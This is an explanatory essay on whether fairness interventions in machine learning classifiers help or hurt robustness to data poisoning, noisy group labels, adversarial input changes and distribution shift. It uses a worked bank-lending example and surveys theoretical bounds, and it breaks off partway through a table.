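# Do fairness interventions make machine learning models more or less robust to attack and distribution shift?

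## What counts as a fairness intervention and as robustness

Banks, hospitals and employers use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a follow-up appointment or an interview. A model trained only for accuracy can treat demographic groups quite differently. Fairness interventions are changes to the data, the training or the decision rule that reduce differences between groups in a model's decisions or errors. A mostly separate line of research studies robustness, which is roughly how well a model performs when someone attacks it or when the data it encounters differs from its training data.

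A bank might train a model on past loan applications to predict who will repay, find that it turns down creditworthy people from one group more often than those from another, and retrain it with a requirement that the two groups' error rates match. Later, a dishonest employee might slip biased records into the next batch of training data, or the bank might open branches in a region where the applicants are different. Does the model then perform better or worse than it would have without the requirement? The comparison is always with an unconstrained model, which is trained on the same data only to minimise average error (called empirical risk minimisation).

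### Four measures of fairness

"Treats the groups alike" can mean several things, and they come apart quickly. Suppose the bank's model makes these decisions on 1,000 applicants (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 400 | 80 |
| Would repay, and approved | 340 | 60 |
| Would default | 400 | 120 |
| Would default, but approved | 100 | 12 |

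Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means approval, and S is the applicant's group. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups on the measure the bank has chosen. A model with a gap of zero fully satisfies that measure.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The model approves 440 of 800 people in group A, or 55%, and 72 of 200 in group B, or 36%. The gap is 19 percentage points.

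Equal opportunity looks only at people who truly belong to the positive class, here those who would repay, and requires the same acceptance rate among them in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

That gives 340 of 400 (85%) against 60 of 80 (75%), a gap of 10 points.

Equalized odds keeps that requirement and adds a matching one for people who would default: the false positive rates must be equal too. The model wrongly approves 25% of group A's defaulters and 10% of group B's, a difference of 15 points. To get a single number, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, took the larger of the two differences:

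Δ = max over y of |P(Ŷ ≠ y | Y = y, S = A) − P(Ŷ ≠ y | Y = y, S = B)|

The gap here is 15 points. A model is δ-fair when Δ is at most δ, and exactly fair when δ is zero.

Risk parity requires each group to have the same average loss, where the loss ℓ is whatever penalty the training procedure assigns to a bad prediction:

E[ℓ | S = A] = E[ℓ | S = B]

When the loss is the error rate, this criterion is usually called accuracy parity. The model gets 160 of 800 people wrong in group A (20%) and 32 of 200 in group B (16%). The gap is only 4 points, and it favors group B, even though that group gets fewer approvals.

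The same decisions therefore have gaps of 19, 10, 15 and 4 points, and closing one gap doesn't close the rest. If the bank matched group A's rates by approving 85% of group B's good payers and 25% of its defaulters, equalized odds would hold. But group B's overall approval rate would be 49% against group A's 55%, because only 40% of group B would repay, compared with half of group A. Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that mathematicians have proved that several common group measures can't all hold at once. A claim that "fairness" helped or hurt robustness therefore applies to one particular measure and may not carry over to another.

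### Where the intervention happens

Cresswell sorts interventions by stage: before training, during it and after it.

Before training, the bank can rebalance its data. Group A has four times as many applicants as group B, so the bank might give each group the same total weight. With 1,000 records, each record from group A then gets a weight of 0.625 and each record from group B gets 2.5.

During training, the bank can build fairness into the thing that the training procedure minimises. One way is a hard constraint: find the model with the lowest loss among those whose gap is at most δ. Another is a penalty:

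minimise over θ: L(θ; D)/n + λ · Δ(θ; D)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the n training examples, L for the total loss over them, and Δ for the fairness gap on those same examples. The number λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily the gap is penalized. When λ = 0, there is no penalty and the bank gets the unconstrained model. Raising λ pushes the gap towards zero but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Both versions control the gap on the training data, so neither guarantees that it will be just as small for next year's applicants.

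After training, the bank can change how it uses the model's scores without changing the model. Suppose the model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. To reach equal opportunity, the bank can lower the cut-off for group B until it approves 68 of the 80 good payers there, which matches group A's rate of 85%.

All of these tools make a single example from the small group count for more, and this side effect matters for nearly everything that follows. With reweighting, one record from group B weighs as much as four from group A. With a constraint or penalty, the effect comes from how rates are calculated: one person is 1/80 of group B's good payers but only 1/400 of group A's, so one changed decision moves group B's acceptance rate five times as far. Separate cut-offs leave the scores unchanged, but the cut-off for group B depends on the few group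 B records that the bank uses to set it.

Suppose somebody adds ten fake records to group B, each with a very poor credit history and the label "repaid". They make up 1% of the data and would barely change an unconstrained model. But group B now appears to have 90 good payers, so the bank must approve 77 of them to reach 85%. The ten fakes score too low to be approved, so the 77 have to come from the 80 real good payers. The bank can lower group B's cut-off until 96% of the real good payers are approved, along with many people who will default. Alternatively, it can keep group B's cut-off where it was and match the groups by being stricter with group A, where about 38 creditworthy people would lose their loans. Chang and colleagues designed their attacks to exploit this kind of effect.

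Giving the small group extra influence can also help. If the bank moves to a region where half the applicants come from group B, a model trained with more weight on group B will probably suit it better. The same intervention could plausibly make a model less robust to attack and more robust to a change in population, which is a good reason to consider the two kinds of robustness separately.

### What can go wrong with a model

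Data poisoning is an attack that adds or alters training examples to damage the trained model. In Chang and colleagues' setup, the bank has n clean examples and the attacker adds εn more, so with 1,000 clean records and ε = 0.1 the attacker adds 100. The bank trains the best model it can on the combined data, subject to its fairness requirement. The attacker anticipates this and chooses the records that will make the resulting model perform as badly as possible on clean data.

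Attackers differ in how they can influence the training data. Somebody inside a lender probably can't invent convincing loan applications, but might influence which real applications end up in the training set. Chang and colleagues call this adversarial sampling. They call it adversarial labelling if the attacker can also flip the recorded outcomes, for instance by influencing the past decisions that serve as labels. In both cases they assume the attacker has the clean training data and knows the type of model, the training settings and the fairness constraint. This assumption is sensible for finding the worst case, but less useful for predicting what a typical attacker would manage.

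Perturbed inputs come later, once the model is in use. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. A loan applicant might move some money between accounts just before applying. Formally, for an input x with true label y, the attacker looks within a small distance ε of x for the version that maximises the model's loss:

x† = argmax of ℓ(θ; x′, y), over all x′ within distance ε of x

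(This ε is a distance. It has nothing to do with the share of poisoned data, but the literature uses the same letter for both.)

Robust error is the share of inputs that the model either already gets wrong or would get wrong after a change of at most the given size. Boundary error is the part of robust error that comes from inputs the model classifies correctly until someone perturbs them. The model in the table gets 192 of 1,000 applicants wrong. If it classifies another 58 correctly but they are so close to the cut-off that a change of the given size would make it get them wrong, the boundary error is 5.8% and the robust error is 25%. The standard defence against such changes is adversarial training, which means training the model on perturbed inputs.

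Distribution shift needs no attacker. It is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, and it comes in several forms:

- The group proportions can change while the data within each group stay the same. This is subpopulation shift. If group B grows from 20% to half of all applicants, the error rate in each group is what it was before, and so are all four fairness gaps. Only the overall error moves, from 19.2% to 18%. People who worry about this kind of shift often look at worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, because no mix of the groups can push overall accuracy below it.
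- The inputs can change while their relation to the outcome does not. Applicants in the new region may be younger, with shorter credit histories, although people with identical records still repay at identical rates.
- The labels can change. In a recession fewer people repay, and an applicant whose file would have signalled a safe loan last year may no longer be one.
- The link between group and label can change. Suppose that in the new region half of group B would repay instead of 40%, and that good and bad payers otherwise look as they did before. The model's error rates among each kind of payer don't move, so the equalized odds gap stays at 15 points. The demographic parity gap shrinks from 19 points to 12.5, without anybody having touched the model.

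When a model moves to a new setting, all of these shifts happen together. A bank that expands into another state, or a hospital that buys a model built elsewhere, sees changes in population, inputs and base rates, and usually can't tell how large each change is.

### Higher score, smaller loss, surviving fairness

Even with the stress pinned down, "more robust" has at least three meanings. Here are two imaginary models before and after the same poisoning attack:

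| | Unconstrained model | Model with a fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean training data | 88% | 81% |
| Accuracy, poisoned training data | 79% | 76% |
| Accuracy lost (points) | 9 | 5 |
| Fairness gap, clean training data (points) | 15 | 2 |
| Fairness gap, poisoned training data (points) | 17 | 13 |

A bank that wants good decisions during an attack should pick the unconstrained model, which is right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the constrained model. A researcher who measures the damage done by the attack would also be correct to call the constrained model more robust, since it loses 5 points while the unconstrained model loses 9. The constrained model had less accuracy to lose because it started at 81%, compared with 88% for the unconstrained model.

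The attack's effect on the fairness gap is separate from its effect on accuracy. After the attack, the constrained model is still fairer than the unconstrained one, with a gap of 13 points against 17. But the bank had accepted a 7-point drop in clean accuracy to get a gap of 2 points, and the attack has undone most of that improvement. A study that reports only accuracy would not show this.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its definition of robustness from an international standard: the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety ...". Read literally, that means a small loss of performance relative to normal conditions. A model that rejects every applicant meets this definition perfectly, because no perturbed input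 can change its decisions. It also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, since every rate involved is zero in both groups, yet it is useless. NIST avoids this problem by making validity and reliability the base on which the other properties rest. Comparisons between models need the same precaution, because a small loss means little unless the starting level of performance is known.

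### The assumption that good properties go together

Most people would guess that a fairer model is also more robust, since fairness and robustness both sound like signs of a well-made model. Official documents also present the two together. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission convened, lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including "technical robustness and safety" and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". NIST also lists seven characteristics, including fairness, "with harmful bias managed". It divides robustness between two others: validity and reliability covers resistance to changing conditions, while security and resilience covers poisoning and adversarial examples.

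Neither body claims that the items on its list strengthen one another, however. The Commission's summary presents the seven requirements as a set and doesn't mention conflict, but the full guidelines do, under accountability, where the expert group asks developers to acknowledge trade-offs between requirements and to document how they resolved them. NIST is blunter and writes that "tradeoffs are usually involved". Its examples are interpretability against privacy, accuracy against interpretability, and privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are sparse, with knock-on effects on fairness. It adds that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. It never pairs fairness with robustness. (The text may not stand for long. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is under revision, and the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove its references to diversity,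 equity and inclusion, among other topics.)

A more technical NIST publication does bring the two together. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defences, warn that a system optimised for adversarial robustness may show "lower accuracy and deteriorated fairness outcomes". They also write that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do poorly on both robustness and fairness. Their warning concerns what robustness work does to fairness, which is the reverse of the bank's question, and one can't simply turn it around. Adversarial training might widen the gap between groups even if closing the gap did nothing to adversarial robustness. They call the full description of such trade-offs an open research problem and recommend evaluating the properties together. (In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public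 comment, with its focus on attacks against AI agents.)

So the belief in mutual reinforcement comes more from the format of these lists than from their text. Its weak form is that a developer can add either fairness or robustness without giving up the other, and its strong form is that adding fairness makes a model more robust. Reviews of conflicts among such properties can't be used to decide between the two forms. Cresswell, for example, deliberately collected only the negative interactions.

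There is a reasonable argument for the strong form. An unconstrained model can get a low average error by relying on patterns that hold for the majority in one particular dataset and fail elsewhere. Those patterns are bad for the minority and are also likely to break when conditions change. If so, unfairness and fragility have a common cause, and an intervention that removes one should reduce the other. The ten fake records are evidence against this argument, because their influence comes from the fairness requirement itself.

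The strong form makes predictions that can be tested. If training data is poisoned, a model with a fairness intervention should lose less accuracy than an unconstrained model with the same share of bad records, and its fairness gap on clean test data should stay close to the gap the developer enforced in training. If inputs are perturbed, its boundary error should be smaller than the unconstrained model's, which requires that the intervention move people away from the cut-off, or at least not crowd them towards it. If group proportions change, its worst-group accuracy should be higher, so that no new mix of applicants can lower its overall accuracy as much. If inputs or labels change, it should lose less accuracy than the unconstrained model. If the link between group and label changes, a model that relied less on stand-ins for group membership should lose less accuracy, and its fairness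 gap should stay small in both the old region and the new one.

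## Proofs about corrupted training data

Theorists who study poisoned data usually assume the worst attacker they can describe, because a guarantee against that attacker also covers every weaker one. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced their standard model, called malicious noise, in 1985. In the bank's case, the attacker gains control of each honest loan record independently with a small probability α. It can replace those records with invented ones, choosing any credit file, group and outcome, whereas Chang and colleagues' attackers had to start from real records. It also knows the true population, the bank's training method and all the other records. The bank sees only the final dataset and can't tell which records are fake.

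Even an unconstrained model loses some accuracy to this attacker. Suppose that 1.01% of applicants have one unusual type of credit file, and that either all of them repay or all of them default. With 10,000 records and α = 1%, about 100 honest records of this type remain, and the attacker turns the roughly 100 records it controls into copies of the unusual file with the opposite outcome. The bank now has about 100 records showing each outcome and no way to tell which are honest, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 1.01% of applicants. In general, the unavoidable loss is α/(1 − α), and plain error minimisation does no worse than that if a perfect rule exists on clean data.

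The bank can halve the loss by tossing a coin for every applicant with the unusual file, since it will then decide correctly for half of them whichever outcome is true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised classifiers can always achieve this halved loss with a reasonable number of training examples, which settled a question from 1999. With or without coins, the loss is "of order α", meaning that it is proportional to α up to a constant factor. A fairness requirement therefore makes the model less robust to this attacker if it can push the loss above order α.

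### Two populations, one dataset

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) uses a construction to show what the same attacker can do to a bank that wants a small fairness gap as well as high accuracy. In a numerical example of that construction, the bank has 100,000 records, and 5% of applicants are in group B. Almost everyone in group A has a type 1 file and repays, and almost everyone in group B has a type 2 file and defaults. Two rare types, 3 and 4, each make up about 0.5% of applicants. In one possible population, type 3 applicants are members of group B who repay, and type 4 applicants are members of group A who default. In the other, types 3 and 4 swap places. The bank can choose between two rules. Both approve type 1 and reject type 2, but one also approves type 3 and the other also approves type 4.

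With α = 1%, the attacker controls about 1,000 records, and about 500 honest records of each rare type remain. The attacker writes 500 fake records of each type, made to look like records of that type from the other population. Type 3 then consists of 500 repaying members of group B and 500 defaulting members of group A, and so does type 4. The bank would see the same data if the other population were the real one. The split would be the same with ten million records, so more data doesn't help. Any method the bank uses will pick the wrong rule at least half the time in at least one of the two populations.

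The right rule approves 99.5% of group A and about 10% of group B, while the wrong rule approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The attack therefore lowers accuracy by 1% and widens the demographic parity gap by 10.6 points, from 89.4 to 100.

More generally, if r is the smaller group's share of the population, the attacker can force both of these with probability at least one half:

extra error ≥ min{ α/(1 − α), 2r(1 − r) }

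extra demographic parity gap ≥ min{ α / (2r(1 − r)(1 − α)), 1 }

The accuracy loss is no larger than an unconstrained model's. The new harm is to fairness, and it grows roughly as α/r. The number of people the attacker confuses the bank about is the same in every case, but they make up a larger fraction of a smaller group. With 1% corruption, the extra gap is 2 points if the groups are equal in size, 3.2 points if group B has 20% of applicants, and 10.6 points if it has 5%. If group B has only 0.5% of applicants, the attacker can force a gap of 100 points, the largest possible.

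For equal opportunity, the formula uses the share of all applicants who both belong to group B and would repay. That share was 8% in the bank's original table, which gives an extra gap of 6.3 points, about twice the figure for demographic parity in the same population.

The rules in this construction depend only on the applicant's file, not on the applicant's group. A rule that also used the group would avoid this problem, because in both populations applicants with rare files repay if they belong to group B and default if they belong to group A. The theorem therefore fits a lender that can't use group membership in its decisions better than one that can.

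Konstantinov and Lampert also proved a version in which accuracy doesn't suffer. Here the fair and unfair rules are equally accurate, and the attacker hides which is which. The bank ends up with a model as accurate as any available to it, but with an unnecessary demographic parity gap of at least α/(2r), or 10 percentage points for a 5% group and 1% corruption. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this more worrying in practice, because people tend to notice an inaccurate model, while a biased one can run for years if nobody records applicants' groups. Attackers can aim for the same result on ordinary datasets. *Adversarial Bias* (2025), for example, describes a poisoning method that substantially worsens fairness with minimal effect on accuracy.

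Could a better attack do even more harm? Not by more than a constant factor. Konstantinov and Lampert showed that a bank can limit the damage by doing something quite ordinary, namely minimising the error on the corrupted data plus λ times the fairness gap on the corrupted data. Given enough records, this weighted total on clean data exceeds the best achievable value by at most

3α + λ · 4α/(r/3 + α)

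The fairness part is again of order α/r, so the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their values aren't close. For equal groups and 1% corruption, the upper bound allows 23 extra percentage points of gap, while the attack forces 2. If one group makes up 5% of the data, the upper bound allows 150 points, which guarantees nothing because a gap can't exceed 100.

They also analysed another method, for cases where a single rule is best on both accuracy and fairness. The bank discards every rule that does much worse than the best one on either measure, then picks any of the remaining rules. This limits the extra error to order α and the extra gap to order α/r, but the bank has to know α and r.

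### Coin flips and demographic parity

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) gave a more optimistic reply in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. They let the bank use different rules for different groups and decide some applications at random. They also assumed unlimited data, which separates the harm done by the attacker from that caused by small samples.

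Their starting point is a limit on how far the attacker can move a group's measured acceptance rate under a fixed rule. The most damaging plan is to put every fake into one group. If that group's share is r, its honest records make up (1 − α)r of the data and the fakes make up α. The fakes are therefore this fraction of the group's records:

α / ((1 − α)r + α)

The measured rate can't move by more than that. With α = 1%:

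| Group's share of applicants | Largest possible shift in its acceptance rate | Shift × share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 0.99% of all applicants |
| 20% | 4.8 points | 0.96% |
| 5% | 16.8 points | 0.84% |
| 1% | 50.3 points | 0.50% |

The middle column shows why small groups are vulnerable. The reply is based on the last column, which shows that undoing even a very large distortion in a small group means changing decisions for fewer than 1% of applicants.

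Suppose that the best fair rule approves half of each group, that group B has 5% of applicants, and that the attacker adds fakes to group B that this rule would approve. Group B's measured acceptance rate rises from 50% to 58.4%. The rise would be close to the full 16.8 points if the rate started near zero, but starting at 50% halves it. The bank can keep the rule but reject a random 14.4% of the group B applicants it would otherwise approve. This returns the measured rate to 50%, so the decisions appear to satisfy demographic parity exactly, and only 0.36% of all applicants get a different decision. Blum and colleagues proved that this kind of correction is always available and changes at most 2α/(1 − α) of all decisions, about 2% here. Because the corrected rule looks fair and is nearly as accurate as the best fair rule, a bank that picks the most accurate fair-looking rule loses only order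 α in accuracy.

Without randomisation, an exact requirement is brittle. Imagine a bank with only two rules, an accurate one that approves both groups at precisely the same rate and one that rejects everybody. A single fake record makes the accurate rule's measured rates unequal. The bank must then reject everybody, which is a mistake for the 48% of applicants who would repay. (Blum and colleagues describe Konstantinov and Lampert as having proved a constant loss of accuracy of this kind. The theorems that Konstantinov and Lampert state put the accuracy loss at order α, and it is the fairness gap that can become as large as possible.)

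Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) confirmed the contrast between deterministic and randomised classifiers in *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*. They studied the most accurate fair classifier for a given population and found that corruption can break the usual accuracy guarantee if the classifier must be deterministic, but that the guarantee holds if it can randomise. The optimal fair classifier randomises its prediction on at most one data point.

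This reassuring result is only about accuracy, though. Blum and colleagues require the bank's rule to look fair on the corrupted data, but they don't measure the gap among real applicants. In the example above, the bank randomly rejects real applicants from group B, so the group's true acceptance rate drops from 50% to 42.8% while group A's stays at 50%. The bank's records show no gap, but the correction has created a real gap of 7.2 points where the original rule had none. The attack leaves the model nearly as accurate as before but partly defeats the purpose of the fairness intervention.

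### The needle in the haystack

Random corrections work for demographic parity because it depends only on whom the bank approves, so the corrections can be applied to any member of group B. Equal opportunity depends on whom the bank approves among those who repay, and the attacker can hide who repays.

The attack is a stronger version of the one with ten fake records in the previous section. Blum and colleagues set the smaller group's share at √α, where α is the share of records the attacker replaces. If α is 1%, group B makes up 10% of applicants, or 1,000 out of 10,000. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the files separate good payers from defaulters perfectly. The attacker replaces 100 records, which leaves about 495 good payers in group B. Each replacement is a group B record with a defaulter's file and the label "repaid". The perfect rule still approves every real good payer,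 but it now appears to accept only 495 of the 595 group B applicants labeled "repaid", or 83%, compared with 100% in group A.

The bank could fix this at once if it could find the 100 fakes, but they look exactly like the real defaulters in group B. Blum and colleagues compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack. The bank has two ways to equalise the measured rates:

- It can approve everybody in group B with a defaulter's file. That brings in the 100 fakes along with 500 real defaulters, who are 5% of all applicants.
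- It can lower group A's rate to 83%, which means rejecting about 756 of the 4,500 good payers there, or 7.6% of all applicants.

Mixtures of the two don't get the loss below 5%. In general, when a fraction α of the data is corrupted, the loss in this construction is at least √α/2. The square root makes equal opportunity surprisingly sensitive to small amounts of corruption. If the bank reduces the share of fake records a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, the loss may fall only tenfold, because an attacker facing a suitably smaller group can still force a loss of 0.5%.

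Blum and colleagues also proved that the loss never exceeds order √α. If the smaller group's share, r, is below about √α, the loss is at most about √α even if the bank gets that whole group wrong. If r is larger, the attacker can't shift the group's measured rate by more than about α/r, which is at most about √α. The attacker does the most damage when r is √α, where the two limits meet.

Agarwal and colleagues list equal opportunity among the measures for which randomised classifiers stay robust, along with demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). This result and the √α bound can both hold, because Blum and colleagues use a different population for each α, with a smaller group whenever α is smaller. If the population stays fixed, their argument gives a loss of order α/r, which shrinks in proportion to α. When corruption is rare, the loss for a bank with a 20%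 minority is therefore much smaller than the √α bound suggests.

### When a small group can spoil the model for everyone

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which allows far more damage in the worst case. Suppose that group B makes up 1% of applicants and α is 1%. The attacker can then copy every group B record and give each copy the opposite outcome, so that every file in group B appears once as repaid and once as defaulted. Any rule must approve good payers and defaulters in group B at the same rate, because their files are identical. Equalized odds requires the same two rates in group A, so the bank must approve good payers and defaulters equally often there too. If half of group A would repay, a model that was perfect before the attack now gets half of its decisions in that group wrong.

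The same copying attack works against several other measures. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group. After the attack, half of the approved applicants in group B appear to default whatever the bank does, so half of those in group A must default as well. Accuracy parity fails for a similar reason, since every rule appears to be wrong about half of group B. Minimax fairness, which minimizes the error in the group for which the model does worst, doesn't require groups to be equal, but the attacker can still ruin the result by making the small group impossible to learn.

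The loss is small when the fairness requirement is calibration. This requirement applies to models that output probabilities. For example, of the people in each group to whom the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, 70% must actually repay. After an attack, the bank can recalibrate each group separately. The fakes shift each forecast by at most their share of the records with that forecast, so the average shift across everyone is of order α. This result requires that the bank be free to choose its forecast levels after the attack. If the bank must also give each forecast equally often in both groups, which Blum and colleagues call parity calibration, the loss returns to 50%.

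| Requirement | Accuracy loss in the worst case | Example with α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Order α | 1%, or 0.5% with coin flips |
| Demographic parity | Order α | A fair-looking rule changes at most 2% of decisions |
| Calibration in each group | Order α | Forecasts shift by about 1 point on average |
| Equal opportunity | Order √α | At least 5%, with a 10% group |
| Equalized odds | Constant | 50%, with a 1% group |
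| Predictive parity | Constant | 50%, with a 1% group |
| Parity calibration | Constant | 50%, with a 1% group |
| Minimax error | Constant, in the worst-off group | 50% in a 1% group |

The ranking reflects whether a measure ties the large group's treatment to outcomes recorded for the small group. Demographic parity ties the groups together but ignores recorded outcomes, while calibration uses outcomes but lets the bank handle each group separately. Equalized odds ties the groups together using recorded outcomes, so false outcomes in group B damage decisions in group A. Equal opportunity does the same, but only for people who repay, which leaves the bank more room to adjust.

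Random noise can also do the damage, without an attacker who tailors the fakes so carefully. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) works through a case in which a decision maker sees a report of each person's true outcome, and the reports are perfect for one group and noisy for the other. Equalized odds then permits only rules that ignore the reports completely. If the same total amount of noise is spread evenly across both groups, the decision maker can follow the reports and satisfy equalized odds.

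One type of fairness, called multiaccuracy, helps with robustness. A predictor is multiaccurate if its forecasts are right on average within every subgroup that a chosen family of simple rules can pick out. Blanc proved that achieving this is equivalent to learning with the lowest possible error when an attacker corrupts labels. A predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated can also be used to build an optimal defence against malicious noise. These results are the best theoretical support so far for the idea that fairness and robustness reinforce each other. But multiaccuracy, like calibration, does not require groups to have equal rates, since it only concerns whether the model is right about each subgroup.

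### How much weight the worst cases can bear

An impossibility theorem applies to every algorithm, but its proof needs only one population, and sometimes one short list of rules, on which the attacker wins. The 50% losses require a group no larger than the attacker's share of the data, and the 5% loss under equal opportunity requires a group of a particular size. A bank whose smallest group makes up 20% of its applicants is therefore safe from those exact attacks at 1% corruption. The theorems don't establish how much a typical attacker would achieve on typical loan data, so experiments are needed to measure it.

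They also measure the loss relative to the best *fair* classifier on clean data. In the imaginary comparison from the previous section, Blum and colleagues' bounds would cover the 5 points that the constrained model lost to poisoning, but not the 7 points that the bank gave up for fairness before any attack. A fairness measure near the top of the table can therefore still leave the bank with the less accurate model.

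The constant losses depend heavily on requiring a gap of exactly zero. Suppose the bank instead penalised the gap with weight λ, and faced the copying attack on equalized odds. Keeping the perfect rule in group A would leave a measured gap of 50 points, which adds λ/2 to the quantity the bank minimises. Tossing coins in group A would remove the gap but add about 0.49 to the error. If λ is below about 1, the bank keeps the accurate rule and accepts the gap. A penalty or a tolerance therefore limits how much accuracy the attacker can destroy, but the resulting model isn't fair on the measure the bank chose.

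The proofs assume an attacker with powers that would be extreme if the target were a bank that keeps its own records. Those powers are more plausible when several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, because a dishonest participant fully controls its own contribution. *Fairis* (2026) considers this setting and argues that a procedure for combining contributions fairly gives such a participant a new target to attack. The theorems also assume that the defender cannot trust any record. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that even a small dataset known to be clean can greatly help the defender.

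Within these limits, the proofs are evidence against the strong form of the belief that good properties go together. No group measure in the table brings the guaranteed loss below that of an unconstrained model, and several make it far worse. This conclusion holds for an attacker who can write anything. An earlier paper by two of the 2023 paper's four authors showed that an equal opportunity constraint can help a model recover when the labels are biased against one group in a regular way. That result belongs with the proofs about changes in the population.

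### Errors in the group labels alone

The record of who belongs to which group is often the weak point. People misreport their group, or the lender never collected it and had to guess from other information. If such errors are random, they do little harm. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) showed that random mixing of the groups shrinks the measured gap by a known factor. If 10% of the people recorded in each group really belong to the other, the measured demographic parity gap is 80% of the true one. A bank that wants a true gap of at most 2 points can therefore aim for a measured gap of at most 1.6. Researchers have since extended guarantees for noisy group labels to other measures, as in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), which deals with how well a model ranks people rather than with a single cut-off.

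An attacker who chooses whose group label to falsify is harder to handle. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, let the attacker inspect all the records, pick any fraction η of them and change the group label on each. This attacker can choose its targets, which the malicious noise model doesn't allow, but can't change files or outcomes. The defence adds a constraint to the usual fairness requirement. Every group must contain enough approved people, even in the corrupted data, that a few false labels can't change its approval rate much. The resulting classifier's error is within about 2η of the best fair classifier's, and its fairness shortfall is of order η/λ. Here λ is not the earlier penalty weight but a lower limit, across all groups, on the share of the population that is both in the group and approved by the best fair classifier.

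If the smallest group has 20% of applicants and the bank approves half of them, λ is 0.1. Celis and colleagues measure fairness as the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest. If the bank aims for a ratio of at least 0.8 and one group label in a thousand is false, their theorem guarantees a true ratio of about 0.73. If one label in a hundred is false, the guaranteed ratio falls to zero.

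For targets above one half, the dependence on λ is unavoidable. Celis and colleagues proved that if λ can be arbitrarily close to zero, no algorithm choosing from a reasonably rich set of rules can guarantee both an error within 50 percentage points of the best fair classifier's and a ratio above one half. This holds for every η above zero.

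## Proofs about small changes to inputs

An attacker who can't change the training data can still change the inputs to the trained model. For example, a loan applicant might move money between accounts just before applying. Whether this works depends on how close the applicant was to the cut-off, so proofs about this kind of attack are mostly about where a fairness requirement puts the cut-off.

### Distance to the decision boundary

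The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model switches from one decision to the other. The distance of an input x from the boundary of a model f is the size of the largest change that can't alter the decision:

Δ(x, f) = the largest ε such that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

If the model compares a single score x with a cut-off θ, this distance is |x − θ|. An attacker who can change scores by at most ε can flip decisions only for people within ε of the cut-off.

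Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote robust error as a sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the ordinary error on unperturbed inputs.

Reducing one part can greatly increase the other. In Zhang and colleagues' example, inputs are spread evenly along a line, and the correct answer alternates between yes and no in intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input is within ε of one with the opposite answer. A classifier that always answers yes has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

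A fairness intervention can therefore raise robust error in two ways. It can cause more mistakes on clean data, which is the familiar loss of accuracy from fairness and affects the bank whether or not anybody attacks. It can also put the boundary where more people are, and only this makes the model more fragile.

### One score and two bell curves

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved that fairness does both in a simple population. (They published a revised version as *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), with the same main theorems.)

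Each person has one score, and the model accepts people with scores above θ. Scores in each class follow a bell curve. In the bank example, defaulters' scores have mean μ₋ and standard deviation 1, while good payers' scores have a higher mean μ₊ and a larger standard deviation K. The two classes are equally common. The fairness measure is accuracy parity, and the protected groups are the classes themselves, so a fair model must have the same error rate for defaulters and good payers.

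Tran and colleagues derived three cut-offs. The fair one is the same number of standard deviations from both means:

θ_fair = μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋)/(K + 1)

The unconstrained one minimises natural error, which happens where the two curves have equal height:

θ_unc = μ₋ − (μ₊ − μ₋)/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √(2(K² − 1) ln K + (μ₊ − μ₋)²)

The robust one minimises robust error. An attacker can push good payers down by ε and defaulters up by ε, so the calculation is the same with each curve moved ε towards the other:

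θ_rob = μ₋ − (μ₊ − μ₋ − (K² + 1)ε)/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √(2(K² − 1) ln K + (μ₊ − μ₋ − 2ε)²)

By the theorem, θ_fair ≤ θ_unc ≤ θ_rob if ε is at most half the distance between the means and K isn't too large. The good payers are more spread out, so more of them fall on the wrong side of the unconstrained cut-off. A fairness requirement corrects this by moving the cut-off down towards the defaulters. But the defaulters are tightly packed, so an attacker can push many people across a cut-off near them, and moving it up improves robustness.

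Suppose the means are −1 and 1, the standard deviations are 1 and 2, and the attacker can change a score by 0.2. The theorem then covers any K up to about 3.6. The formulas and the normal distribution give these values (rounded, so some sums are off by 0.1):

| | Fair | Unconstrained | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
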